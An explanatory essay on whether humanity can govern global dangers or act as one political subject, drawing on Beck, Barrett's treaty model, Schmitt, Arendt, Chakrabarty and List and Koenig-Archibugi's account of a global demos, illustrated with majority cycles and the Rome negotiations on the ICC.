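# Governing dangers that threaten everyone, and whether humanity can act as a political subject

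## The question Ulrich Beck asked in 1986, and the terms it needs

A diffuse risk is a danger that crosses borders, has many causes and many potential victims, and cannot be caused or removed by any one actor alone. Climate change is the familiar example. A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could do severe harm to people across the whole world, up to human extinction. The two categories only partly overlap. A large nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, but a handful of governments could start one. Both kinds of risk endanger more people than any one institution exists to protect. Each government looks after the inhabitants of its own territory, and none governs the whole world. States can sign treaties, scientists can issue warnings, and campaigners can appeal to humanity in general, but it is far from obvious that humanity can respond.

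The German sociologist Ulrich Beck put this difficulty into two questions in his book *Risk Society*, which appeared in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident. *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011) notes that he had conceived the book some years before the accident. By 1990 the German Sociological Association was alluding to his ideas in the title of its conference, according to the introduction to the English edition (1992). The questions come at the end of the first chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, and Beck leaves them unanswered.

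### From shared danger to a missing actor

The great quarrels of industrial society were about wealth, which everyone wants. Beck thought that since the early 1970s at the latest, West Germans had also begun to quarrel about the hazards of producing wealth, such as radioactivity and toxins in food, air and water. Nobody wants these hazards, and hardly anybody can perceive them. It takes instruments and theories to find pesticide residues in breast milk, and a further chain of inference to connect the residues with anyone in particular. Beck imagines a woman nursing her son on a housing estate outside Munich. The chain leads from her to the chemical industry, to the farmers who buy its products, to the European rules that push those farmers into specialised mass production, and to the authorities that license the chemicals. Each can blame the next. Beck writes that "everyone is cause and effect,"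 and so nobody is responsible. In *World at Risk*, he later called one of the defining features of global risks "delocalization".

These hazards also cross borders. Rich countries that ship their pesticides abroad get them back in fruit, cacao beans and tea leaves. Norway and Sweden, with little heavily polluting industry of their own, lose trees to other countries' smoke. Beck calls the people linked by such hazards a "community of danger". He expects conflict among them, since some people profit from hazards while others suffer from them, and both sides fight over what counts as dangerous. But he thinks this conflict splits society less cleanly than the conflict over wealth, because sufficiently large damage wipes out the profits too. Members of different classes, parties and age groups were already joining the same citizens' movements against nuclear power and toxic waste. Beck supposes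 that, while class societies could organise themselves as nation states, communities of danger would ultimately fit only inside the United Nations, which makes a world society "a little more real or at least more urgent".

Beck then undercuts his own argument. Under the heading "The Political Vacuum", he observes that the new communities have no base in actual politics. Parties, unions and industry associations each represent a clientele and know how to bargain with familiar opponents. A danger that threatens both sides does not fit this routine. National governments put their own countries first, and Beck cannot say what sort of institution could deal with such a danger.

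He also cannot say who would demand one. Nineteenth-century theorists of class society could point to the proletariat, and Beck thinks they had good reason to. But the workers' movement achieved so much that it now mostly defends what it has won. He can find nothing to take its place except the fact that everybody is a victim. He therefore asks, "can intangible, universal afflictions be organized politically at all?" and then, "Is 'everyone' capable of being a political subject?" He suspects that people infer a common will too readily from the global reach of a danger. A threat to everyone may just as well lead people to look away or find a scapegoat.

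Fear might hold such a community together. Beck reduces the two kinds of society to two sentences, "I am hungry" and "I am afraid". Hungry people want something definite, a share of the pie, whereas frightened people want to be spared. He doubts that fear is enough, because frightened people may be bad at compromise or turn to fanaticism, and a little counter-information may scatter them.

In a footnote to the passage, Beck calls the argument incomplete because "it denies the reflexive politicization of risk conflicts". The footnote cites his own work from 1988 to 1992, so he must have added it after the first edition. He seems to mean a process he describes earlier in the chapter. Once the public accepts that industry is killing the forests, decisions about products and equipment that firms used to make in private become matters of public dispute. If so, the conflict itself may create the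 missing political actor. Beck is more hopeful still in his later writing about a "cosmopolitan moment", in which common threats bring people to recognise one another across cultures.

The historian Lawrence Culver, who was in a group that questioned Beck in Munich in 2010, had a different worry. In his contribution to Culver and colleagues, he argues that climate change does not threaten everyone equally. Bavaria can pay for adaptation in a way that Bangladesh cannot, and some island states may disappear. He thinks the Cold War fits Beck's theory better, since many people then feared that all of civilisation could end at any moment. Beck's question still stands, but the word "everyone" can obscure the fact that people who face the same hazard can have very different reasons to act, and that some of them can hope to pay for protection.

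### Governing a danger and acting as one

Beck runs his two questions together, and they need separating. One concerns results: can any institutions, whoever runs them, bring the danger down? The other concerns the endangered people themselves, and whether they can become a political subject, meaning a group that can form a common will, decide and act on it. A state can do this, and so can an organised movement. A community of danger, as Beck uses the phrase, need not be able to do anything, because exposure to the same threat is all it takes to belong. Somewhere in between lies a global public: people in many countries who attend to the same problem and form opinions on it, without necessarily having any power to decide. (Whether the world's people could also be a demos, a people who rule themselves, is a stricter question again.)

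A danger can be governed without a global political subject, that is, without humanity deciding anything together. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, nearly every country agreed to phase out the worst of them. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett attributes this success to states' incentives. He argues that the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. Restrictions on trade with non-members then made it costly for the rest to stay out.

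Conversely, a political subject can act and still fail to stop a danger. Suppose that in the 1980s every Swede had agreed that the forests must be saved, and parliament had acted the next day. Sweden is a political subject if anything is, but smoke from other countries would have kept killing its trees. A political subject that included all of humanity could act on the sources of that smoke, but this would not be enough for every hazard. Radioactive waste that already exists will remain, however people vote.

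### A hundred countries and one treaty

Beck, a sociologist, looked for what might bind people together. Economists and political scientists have explained why people who share a danger so often fail to act together, even when they are not apathetic, ignorant or panicked. Their explanation is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit, such as a stable climate, while leaving others to provide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the problem is implicit in what Thomas Hobbes wrote about the authority of the state, and David Hume later described it explicitly. Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest.

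Barrett turned this into a theory of treaties, first in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and then in a simpler model in 1998. A small example with illustrative numbers shows how it works.

Suppose each of 100 identical countries can make an effort that costs it 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If *z* countries make the effort, each of them gets *z* − 3.5 and each of the others gets *z*. A country that acts alone loses 2.5, so without an agreement nobody acts and everyone gets 0. If all 100 act, each gets 96.5.

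In Barrett's model of treaty negotiation, each country first chooses whether to join. The members then decide together on whatever is best for them as a group. Finally, each outsider does nothing, because that is best for itself. Barrett assumes that members always keep their promises, so cheating plays no part in what follows.

- Three members would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 each by making the effort, so they sensibly agree to do nothing, and everyone gets 0. A fourth country has a reason to join, because four can do better than that.
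- Four members get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 each. If one leaves, the other three stop, and the leaver drops from 0.5 to 0. So nobody leaves. Nobody joins either: an outsider is already getting 4 for free, and as a fifth member it would get 1.5.
- Five members get 1.5 each. If one leaves, the remaining four still find the effort worthwhile, and the leaver gets 4. So somebody leaves.

Every larger group has the same problem as the group of five. In a treaty of all 100 countries, a country that leaves raises its payoff from 96.5 to 99, since the other 99 countries carry on without it. The only treaty that both achieves something and gives no member a reason to leave has four members. In Barrett's general result, this number is the smallest whole number above the ratio of the effort's cost to the benefit it brings each member. Here that ratio is 3.5. The world then gets a total of 386, or 4 percent of the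 9,650 it could have had, and each of the four countries that do all the work gets an eighth of what each free-rider gets.

Countries can't credibly threaten to abandon the whole treaty if anyone leaves, because carrying out the threat would also punish the 99 who remain. They would get 95.5 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping, and since they can meet and talk, they would agree to carry on. If governments did believe the threat, it would work, because a deserter would fall from 96.5 to 0. Barrett proves that the same weakness remains when countries deal with each other repeatedly. With these numbers, full cooperation would still be possible among at most four countries.

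If the cost of the effort rises from 3.5 to 99.5, all 100 countries will join and stay, because the treaty would now collapse if one of them left. But each country gains only 0.5 from it. In this model, countries can sustain a universal treaty only when they have little to gain from it.

The model behind this result is simple. Its countries are all alike, they can choose only full effort or none, and they can threaten to withhold only that effort. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) reviews the work that has followed. Standard versions that let countries vary their effort predict even smaller treaties, with at most three members, yet 37 countries committed themselves to cuts under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement. Part of the gap arises because undemanding treaties attract more members. But Harstad also lists measures that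 can hold a demanding treaty together, including trade sanctions against outsiders, payments to reluctant members and longer commitments. The small number is best read as a prediction for treaties without such measures, and as a reason to examine what larger treaties have added.

Barrett has also examined Beck's last doubt, which was whether fear can make people cooperate. He starts from an experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues, in which six players with €40 each could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds, without talking to one another. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left, and if it fell short, each had a 90 percent chance of losing everything. Paying €2 every round would have left each player with a certain €20, against an expected €4 if nobody paid, yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett (2012) argues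 in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that players who could negotiate a treaty should have reached it easily, because everyone knew the threshold and a country that dropped out would have brought the burden back on itself. When nobody knows the threshold, the temptation to free-ride returns, because doing a little less makes disaster only a little more likely and most of that extra risk falls on others. Beck feared that frightened people would be irrational, but in Barrett's model even rational people who are frightened leave the effort to others.

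### What to ask of an actual danger

What happens in a given case depends on particular people and institutions, so neither Beck's argument nor Barrett's arithmetic can settle it. Four questions help to identify those people and institutions.

One question is who made the danger visible. Victims cannot see Beck's hazards for themselves, so someone with instruments and access to the press or a government has to persuade them that the hazards exist. Another question is who could decide or refuse. In the example, any country may stay out of the treaty. In practice, some refusals wreck an agreement while others hardly matter, and a few governments or firms may jointly control the whole decision.

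What enforced the decision? It may have been a court, a trade sanction, or the self-interest of the countries that signed. If nothing enforced it, the four-member treaty is the result to expect. And who claimed to speak for humanity? Beck points out that the victims of a nuclear accident include people not yet born, who cannot choose a spokesman. No living person has a mandate from everybody else either, but scientists, heads of state and protest movements still make the claim. Sometimes a global public supports them, but even a large following may have no way to turn its opinion into a decision.

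## Does shared danger create a political community, or does that take an enemy?

In 1986 Beck could not say who would demand action against a danger that threatens everybody. Twenty years later he thought the danger itself might produce such people. *World at Risk*, published in German in 2007, argues that global risks force people to deal with strangers they would otherwise ignore. A rival view holds that a political community always forms against someone, so a community of all human beings would have nobody to oppose. The German jurist Carl Schmitt stated this view most sharply, between the world wars.

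### Beck's "cosmopolitan moment"

Cosmopolitanism usually means the moral view that all human beings belong to one community and owe one another something. Beck also uses the word for the process by which people's lives become entangled with those of distant strangers, whether they like it or not. This can happen to people who don't hold the moral view. The "cosmopolitan moment" comes when a shared threat makes them notice the entanglement.

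Beck explains how he thinks this works in his 2009 article *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*. A catastrophe happens in a particular place, but a risk is the anticipation of a catastrophe, which people can share wherever they live. Television lets them share it at the same moment, as it did on 11 September 2001. After the shock they cannot shut the problem out, because no border stops it, so governments and groups that want nothing to do with one another have to talk. The people who bear a risk ask who made the decision that endangers them, and Beck thinks they have a right to a say in it. Governments find that no country can solve the problem alone, and they start to cooperate out of self-interest.

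In a 2006 lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck used Hurricane Katrina as an example. Pictures of flooded New Orleans showed Americans, and everyone else, how poor many of the city's Black residents were, which no party or social movement had managed to get the country to notice.

He does not think this outcome is certain. In the same lecture, and again in *World at Risk*, he lists three possible reactions to dangers that nobody can control: denial, apathy and transformation. He thinks denial is built into modern culture, with its repeated promises of safety, and he compares apathy to postmodern nihilism. Transformation is the cosmopolitan moment. Here he borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that a shock can free people to begin something new because they can no longer take the old arrangements for granted. He says much less about why people would react this way rather than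 with denial or apathy.

Beck concludes that shared danger brings unity and disintegration at the same time. He recalls that the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s led to violence against minorities, whom their neighbours used as scapegoats. Europeans and Americans, he writes, disagreed so sharply about whether terrorism or climate change was the more urgent danger that they lived "in different worlds". He also describes the solidarity that follows a televised disaster, but adds in brackets that it lasts only for the moment.

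The sociologist Levy (2017), in *Risk and the cosmopolitanization of solidarities*, gives the thesis a longer history. He writes that national solidarity became the main bond between people only around the middle of the nineteenth century, and that classical sociologists saw it as a response to the uncertainties of modern life. If those uncertainties helped create nations, new risks could help create wider solidarities. Levy claims only that global risks are a precondition for these. People would still have to organize them. He adds that people rank dangers, and that someone who is hungry or ill will probably worry less about the climate.

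Levy plausibly treats the new nationalism in Europe and elsewhere as a reaction to cosmopolitan trends, but this reading exposes a weakness in the theory. Beck, too, reads outbreaks of hatred towards strangers as a sign that nobody can escape the new global awareness. If both sympathy and hatred confirm the thesis, it is hard to see what would count against it, yet Beck himself insists that a theory of society must be open to refutation. It would be easier to test the narrower claim that, after a shared shock, more people become willing to give foreigners a say in decisions that affect them, and remain willing some years later.

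Two other contributors to the volume in which Culver questioned Beck also had doubts. Lousley, in *Risk and Power*, finds the theory too abstract and thinks it gives too little attention to power. She asks, in effect, how much political agency people have left if global risks impose unity on them, and how unequal they are when they meet. This is slightly unfair to the 2009 article, which distinguishes people who take risks from people who have to live with them, and stresses that the powerful can shift dangers onto others. But the article's political proposals mostly concern states and international organisations. Beck does not explain how a fishing village, for example, would get its promised say in another country's energy policy.

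In *Enforced Cosmopolitanization and the Staging of Risks*, Egner objects that Beck's slogan "cooperate or fail" may be idealistic and Eurocentric, because people in different parts of the world see nuclear energy and climate change differently. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China was building new ones. The two countries can hardly unite against the danger of nuclear power when one of them regards it as a solution.

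### Schmitt's case against humanity as a political unit

Schmitt published the first version of *The Concept of the Political* in 1927 and a longer one in 1932. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he sided with the Nazis once Hitler was in power, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents and never repented. Scholars still argue about how far his earlier theory disposed him to support the Nazis. Theorists on the left have nevertheless built on his account of conflict, so his argument needs an answer whatever one thinks of him.

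1. Morality rests on the distinction between good and evil, and politics has a basic distinction of its own, between friend and enemy. An enemy is a group of people whom another group may actually have to fight and kill. The enemy need not be wicked, and may even be a good trading partner.
2. A political community decides for itself who its enemy is, and can ask its members to risk their lives.
3. Such a community therefore presupposes at least one other community outside it.
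4. Humanity includes every human being. Enemies do not stop being human, so humanity as a whole has nobody to fight, "at least not on this planet".
5. Humanity therefore cannot be a political community.

In Schmitt's view, a state that covered the whole earth would be a state in name only. Its inhabitants would have no closer bond than the tenants of an apartment building, the customers of a gas company or the passengers on a bus. He does not rule out a united world. If conflict between groups ever became inconceivable, he writes, people would still have law, art, business and entertainment, but no politics.

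Suppose, though, that the bus driver faints. The passengers agree that a woman in the front row should take the wheel, and she stops the bus. They have briefly become a political subject without an enemy. Schmitt could reply that stopping a bus is not politics, but that would only describe how he uses the word.

Schmitt's view has more force when people must decide who will bear a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that any distinction, such as one of language or religion, becomes political once it sorts people into groups willing to fight each other. The danger itself could create such a distinction, since people who stand to lose their coast and people who stand to lose their oil revenue might come to see each other as enemies. A shared danger would then have created at least two political communities in Schmitt's sense, which is close to what Beck observed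 when he wrote about disintegration.

Schmitt also warns that, since humanity cannot wage war, anyone who claims to fight in its name is really a particular state that has taken the word for itself. That state excludes its opponent from humanity, and people permit themselves anything against an outlaw. Adapting a remark by the French anarchist Proudhon, he writes that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat." He had in mind the League of Nations, the association of states founded after the First World War, which he thought could serve as a tool for whichever powers controlled it. Critics of modern policies made in the name of global security share this suspicion.

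Schmitt's warning that people who appeal to humanity are cheating does not depend on his definition of politics, and it is the more durable part of his case. But he overstates it. He himself mentions that eighteenth-century writers appealed to humanity to attack the privileges of an aristocracy that already held power. Whether a speaker is cheating depends on who is speaking, what they want, and whether the people they claim to represent can contradict them.

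### Does an "us" need a "them"?

Many people who reject Schmitt's politics still believe that every "us" requires a "them". In *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, the political philosopher Abizadeh (2005) examines two arguments that seem to support this belief.

The recognition argument comes from Hegel, who holds that I can see myself as a self only if someone else recognises me as one and I recognise that person in turn. The dialogic argument comes from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that people develop a sense of who they are in conversation with others. Both arguments concern individuals, so applying them to humanity requires the further assumption that a group, like a person, needs someone outside it to recognise it or talk to it.

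Abizadeh replies that this extra step is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts. Bertrand Russell's example is that every human being has a mother, but the human race does not. Faulkner (2011), in *The Muslim Community through the Muslim Individual*, quotes Abizadeh's reason for treating the cases differently. A person needs recognition from outside because no part of a person has the independent agency to provide it. A group's members do have that agency, so they can recognise and talk to one another even if the group includes everyone.

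Abizadeh argues that Schmitt confuses internal with external sovereignty. Internal sovereignty is supreme authority over the people within a state, and external sovereignty is a state's independence from other states. Only external sovereignty requires other states to exist, since a state can pass and enforce laws at home without them. Abizadeh also grants that an identity requires some contrast, but he denies that the contrast must be with outsiders. A country can instead define itself by its break with a past dictatorship.

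Morozov (2019), in *Community Beyond Hegemony?*, thinks this misses what Abizadeh's opponents mean. Abizadeh pictures a community as a collection of individuals who are each either in or out. Morozov follows the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who start from conflict between political positions. On their view, people who differ in countless ways become an "us" only by opposing something they cannot accept, and the resulting division can fall anywhere, including within a country. A movement that claimed to include everyone would still depend on such a division, and Morozov thinks its claim would hide the exclusion.

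Morozov is surely right that a world community would have opponents, since any decision to close coal mines defeats somebody. But people who lose a vote usually remain citizens, and many countries go through decades of bitter argument without either side expecting to kill the other. Morozov also makes the stronger claim that only antagonism can draw a community's border. That claim follows from a particular theory of what the social world is made of, and readers who do not share the theory have little reason to accept the claim.

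Abizadeh's reply works, then, but it shows only that a global identity is logically possible, and he allows that it may face many other obstacles. He gives people no motive to identify with humanity, and a shared identity does not by itself enable them to make decisions together. Many Germans regarded themselves as one people for decades before they got a common state in 1871, after wars against Denmark, Austria and France. Their history cannot show that a community needs an enemy, but it does show that having one can help people build a state.

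Abizadeh also leaves Schmitt's worry about people who speak for humanity unresolved. Sabet (2021), in *Universal Solidarity and the Particular*, notes that sceptics question whether a universal human identity is desirable as well as whether it is possible. They fear it would not do justice to the particular identities and experiences that make up people's lives. Even if all members recognise one another in principle, some of them may still have most of the say in defining the identity they share.

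### Arendt on solidarity from fear

Hannah Arendt took up the question in *Karl Jaspers: Citizen of the World?*, a 1957 essay on the German philosopher who had taught her. Much as Beck later would, she starts by observing that all peoples have a common present for the first time, and that events on one side of the earth shock people on the other. But they have no common past, and nothing guarantees them a common future. For her, the strongest symbol of their unity is the possibility that a few politicians in one country will start an atomic war that ends human life.

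Arendt calls the bond that comes from this fear "negative solidarity." It gives people a shared interest in an agreement not to use the weapons. But agreements rest on good faith, which may fail, so people also share a wish that the world were a little less unified. Beck uses the same phrase in 2009 to describe the solidarity that global risks create, and he mentions the same wish. He sees this solidarity as a stage on the way to cooperation, while Arendt is less confident that it leads anywhere.

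Arendt finds political responsibility missing. Citizens answer for what their government does in their name, even if they personally did nothing wrong, and they can bear this because they have some part in governing. If this responsibility extended to the whole world, it might become unbearable, since people would have to answer for events they cannot influence. Arendt therefore expects many of them to respond with apathy, isolationist nationalism or desperate rebellion against every authority. Beck also lists apathy, but nationalism and rebellion describe the politics of frightened people better than his "denial" does.

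Like Schmitt, Arendt believes that politics requires a plurality of states, and she thinks a single sovereign power over the earth would end citizenship. But she values this plurality because states limit one another's power, whereas Schmitt thinks a state needs an enemy. She can therefore hope for a worldwide federation held together by mutual agreements. On Schmitt's premises, such a federation could only be an alliance against somebody or an administrative office.

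Her distinction also helps explain why fear might be enough for some tasks but not others. Each government can keep an agreement never to use a weapon by holding back, but an agreement to stop burning fossil fuels requires people to rebuild power stations, heating and transport over several decades, and to settle who will pay. Fear may persuade them that somebody ought to do this, but they can still leave it to others, as in Barrett's model.

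### Chakrabarty and the species that nobody experiences

In *The Climate of History* (2009), the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty considers climate change, which billions of people help to cause, whereas only a few identifiable people can order the use of nuclear weapons. Humans have always altered their surroundings, he writes, as other animals do. Now there are so many of them, burning so much fossil fuel, that together they act on the planet as a geological force. No individual has this effect, so the actor seems to be the human species.

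Chakrabarty adds that nobody has ever experienced being a species. A woman can feel a hot summer and remember her country's history, but she can only infer, with the help of climate science, that she belongs to a collective that is warming the earth. Beck's nursing mother similarly could not experience the harm directly, but in Chakrabarty's case people cannot experience the collective causing it either.

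When Chakrabarty says that humans have become a geological agent, he means that they jointly cause an effect. He does not suppose that they jointly chose it, since a geological agent, such as a volcano, need not have intentions. He does not expect humans to acquire a common identity either. He proposes a global approach to politics without the myth of one, and he calls the history behind it a "negative universal history", since only a sense of catastrophe unites its subjects. His position is close to Arendt's, though the catastrophe she describes would take hours rather than centuries.

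In *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014), Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, two human ecologists in Sweden, criticized talk of humanity as a single agent. Steam power spread because a small number of British factory owners invested in it, partly to gain an advantage over their workers, and not because the species chose it. Malm and Hornborg calculate that rich capitalist countries, with less than a fifth of the world's population, had produced nearly three quarters of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850. They argue that blaming "humanity" for these emissions hides who was responsible for them.

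They also object to Chakrabarty's remark that the climate crisis offers the rich no lifeboats. Like Culver, they think that wealth buys protection, and they compare the Netherlands with Bangladesh, and Black with white neighbourhoods of New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina. Beck took the same storm as evidence that a disaster can make people see one another. Both readings may be correct, since the pictures shocked the world by showing how unequally the storm had struck. But seeing poor people suffer in a disaster does not oblige anyone to share power with them.

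Chakrabarty answered his critics in *Climate and Capital* (2014) with a thought experiment about a world with the same population and reliance on cheap fossil fuel as ours, but with wealth spread evenly. That world would be fairer, but its climate would be worse, because billions of people who now consume very little would consume more. Inequality therefore cannot be the whole explanation of the danger.

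Malm and Hornborg are still right that the species as a whole is not the culprit, because some people caused far more of the warming than others, and that matters for deciding who should pay. Chakrabarty is writing about what would have to change, and he is right that distributing coal fairly would not help. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, since neither believes that humanity ever decided to warm the planet.

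If Malm and Hornborg are right about the past, however, Beck concluded too quickly in 1986 that nobody is responsible. If certain firms and governments did most of the harm, their victims have someone to organise against, as workers once did. Their movement would be a political subject, but it would not include everyone. Even if it defeated coal mine owners, it might still have to persuade several billion people who want electricity to get it some other way.

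## When could the world's people decide as one?

No government or victims' movement includes everyone who stands to gain or lose from burning coal. To decide the matter together, all those people would need a rule for who gets a vote, but they could not vote on that rule without already knowing who may vote on it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) think it has drawn attention away from the separate problem of whether the people with a vote could then agree on anything and act on it.

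### Who should have a vote

A maxim of Roman law holds that "what touches all must be approved by all." Edward I of England used it in 1295 when he summoned his bishops and abbots to parliament. Its modern descendant is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), the political philosopher Robert Goodin defends giving votes to distant people. He argues that neighbours have good reason to vote together because they deal with one another often, about many things, with serious effects and little chance of avoiding it. Living nearby matters only as a sign that people deal with one another in these ways. Since people far apart now do so too, Goodin would add a higher tier of government, confined to matters that cross borders, in which everyone affected has one vote.

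That tier would need a broad agenda. Any one decision matters far more to some people than to others, but Goodin expects the differences to roughly balance out over many decisions. A parliament for the climate alone would lack this advantage. It also could not rely on people to report how much they had at stake, since they would exaggerate to get more votes.

A narrower principle would give a vote only to people whom a law binds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* illustrates the difference with a country outside the World Trade Organization, whose people need not follow the organisation's rules but are still affected by them. Many cross-border dangers also affect people who are not bound by the relevant laws. A farmer in Bangladesh, for example, does not have to obey American law on power stations but could lose a lot because of it.

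The British political theorist David Held, writing with Anthony McGrew, thought that such problems create "overlapping communities of fate", which are much like Beck's communities of danger. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka objected, in a passage that List and Koenig-Archibugi quote, that people belong to the same community of fate only if they "care about each other's fate" and want to share it. He also thinks people govern themselves best, and perhaps only, in territories with a common language or nationality.

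Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that having a stake in a decision is not enough to entitle someone to a vote. Job applicants have a lot at stake, but they don't sit on the selection committee. They are entitled to fair consideration, and Miller thinks the same is usually true of outsiders affected by a decision. He would draw boundaries around people who can be political equals and feel some solidarity with one another. In a stable group that decides many questions, each member can expect to win some of the time, and solidarity helps the losers accept the result.

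The comparison with a selection committee does not fit a shared danger very well. A committee can be impartial because its members do not want the job themselves, but voters in a rich country who decide how much coal to burn have a stake in the result. Miller's point about solidarity is harder to answer, because a world majority would depend on the people it outvoted to carry out much of what it decided.

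List and Koenig-Archibugi describe two ways to close the gap between the people a decision affects and the smaller group who feel they belong together. Governments and movements can try to widen people's sense of who belongs, or states can try to keep the effects of their decisions at home. Neither always works. A country can keep the effects of greenhouse gases at home only by not emitting them, which is what the dispute is about.

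### A group that could act like a state

List and Koenig-Archibugi think there are good reasons to treat all of humanity as a possible demos on global issues, but they accept that people can reasonably disagree. They are more interested in what a group must be like to govern itself, whoever belongs to it.

List and Koenig-Archibugi start from the idea of a group agent, an organised group that holds views and goals of its own and acts on them, such as a company, a court or a well-run state. People who happen to share a subway carriage are not a group agent, though they could become one by organising themselves. List and Koenig-Archibugi define a demos as a collection of people, picked out by the appropriate membership rule, who could in principle be organised democratically to function as a state-like group agent, so a demos need not be a group agent yet.

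"Could" here means that the group would do this in some feasible circumstances that people can reach from where they are now. "Democratically" rules out a population that only a dictator could hold together. "State-like" leaves room for something less than a full state. The population of a stable democracy easily meets the definition, but that of Yugoslavia during its break-up did not. In practice, a group must meet two conditions to have this capacity.

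- **External coherence.** On the issues that need a decision, it is possible to ascribe consistent preferences to the group as a whole, using a democratic criterion such as majority vote.
- **Internal cohesion.** The members have enough meta-agreement on those issues, meaning that they agree on what the dispute is about even if they disagree on the answer. They may also need to agree outright on a few fundamentals, such as the constitution.

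### Three blocs and no answer

Majority preferences can be inconsistent even when every individual's preferences are consistent. List and Koenig-Archibugi show this with an invented vote on climate policy. There are three options: all countries cut their emissions (*x*), only rich countries do (*y*), or none do (*z*). The world's people fall into three blocs of equal size.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
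|---|---|---|---|
| Many Europeans | *x*: all cut | *y*: only the rich cut | *z*: none cut |
| Some of the world's poor | *y*: only the rich cut | *z*: none cut | *x*: all cut |
| Climate sceptics | *z*: none cut | *x*: all cut | *y*: only the rich cut |

The Europeans and the sceptics prefer *x* to *y*, so *x* beats *y* by two to one. The Europeans and the poor prefer *y* to *z*, so *y* beats *z*. But the poor and the sceptics prefer *z* to *x*, so *z* beats *x*. This is a majority cycle, in which two thirds of the world's people would prefer another option whichever one was chosen. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

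The result would then depend on whoever arranged the voting. If the chair put *x* against *y* and then the winner against *z*, the world would choose *z*. Starting with *y* against *z* would lead to *x*, and starting with *x* against *z* would lead to *y*.

If every possible combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the number of people and options grew. The political scientist William Riker used this kind of reasoning to attack the idea of a general will even within one country. List and Koenig-Archibugi are less worried, because real opinions are never spread so evenly, and even a small departure from an even spread can make cycles much rarer. Researchers have found surprisingly few cycles in practice, although List and Koenig-Archibugi know of no study that looked for them across borders.

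Removing the cycle would not be enough, however. Suppose, for illustration, that population growth raises the second bloc to 52 percent of the world, leaving 24 percent in each of the others. Now *y* beats *x* by 52 to 48 and *z* by 76 to 24, so the majority consistently holds that only rich countries should cut. This makes the group more coherent without making it more cohesive, because nobody has changed their mind. Many of the people who would have to make the cuts presumably live among the 48 percent who preferred that all countries share them.

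To measure cohesion, List and Koenig-Archibugi use an idea from the economist Duncan Black. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that everyone likes options less the further they are from their favourite, in either direction. Take the line "none cut, only the rich cut, all cut". The Europeans have their peak at one end and the poor have theirs in the middle. The sceptics do not fit, because they like the middle option least. Perhaps they think that cuts are a mistake but that, if there must be cuts, everyone should share them. If so, they are arguing about fairness while the others argue about how much to cut. Rearranging the line does not help, because the middle option must not be anyone's last choice, and each of the three options is the last choice of one bloc.

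If the sceptics came to prefer cuts by a few countries to cuts by all, everyone's preferences would fit on the line. The three blocs would still have different favourites, but *y* would beat each alternative by two to one. Black proved more generally that when preferences are single-peaked, there are no majority cycles and no option can defeat the favourite of the person in the middle. The losers can also see the winner as a compromise, because it lies between the extremes on a scale they accept.

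"Proximity to single-peakedness" is the share of a population that belongs to the largest subgroup with single-peaked preferences. Three equal blocs score two thirds, since any two of them together have single-peaked preferences. With three options this is the lowest possible score, because there is always some option that no more than a third of the people put last. After the second bloc grows to 52 percent, the score rises to 76 percent, even though nobody has adopted anyone else's view of the issue. This example shows why List and Koenig-Archibugi are right to caution that their measures, like a simple medical test, can support a diagnosis but not prove it.

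### The vote in Rome

Their real-world example is the founding of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Governments failed to create such a court during the Cold War. When they tried again in the 1990s, they split into three camps.

The "Like-Minded" group wanted a strong court that could prosecute without the consent of the UN Security Council or the states concerned. A second camp wanted the court to be subordinate to the Security Council, partly because a strong court might indict its members' soldiers serving abroad. A third camp wanted a weak court or none, and its main fear was that the great powers could use a court against weaker states.

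Delegates usually stated only their first choice, so List and Koenig-Archibugi infer their other preferences from their arguments. By their account, the Like-Minded preferred a subordinate court to a weak one, the second camp preferred a weak court to a strong one, and the third preferred a strong, independent court to a subordinate one. These preferences form the same kind of cycle as in the climate example, so in an early vote, each option might have had a majority against it.

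Instead, delegates talked for years, in two formal sessions in 1995, six more from 1996 to 1998 and a final conference in Rome. The Like-Minded states made little use of threats or rewards. They held regional conferences, and a coalition that grew to more than 800 organisations gave small delegations legal advice and translated documents for them. In 1998, 120 governments voted for a treaty that created a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. The chair helped by assembling a package with some concessions, but List and Koenig-Archibugi attribute the result mainly to growing support for the Like-Minded position. Scholars of the negotiations trace that growth to deliberation.

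They conclude that coherence and cohesion both increased. The evidence for coherence is better. Most states that had taken no clear position came to support something close to the Like-Minded view, while the other two camps gained few supporters. One camp may therefore have outgrown the others, much as the second bloc did in the climate example by having more children. Persuading undecided governments is a greater achievement than that, but it does not show that the opponents had come to see the issue the same way.

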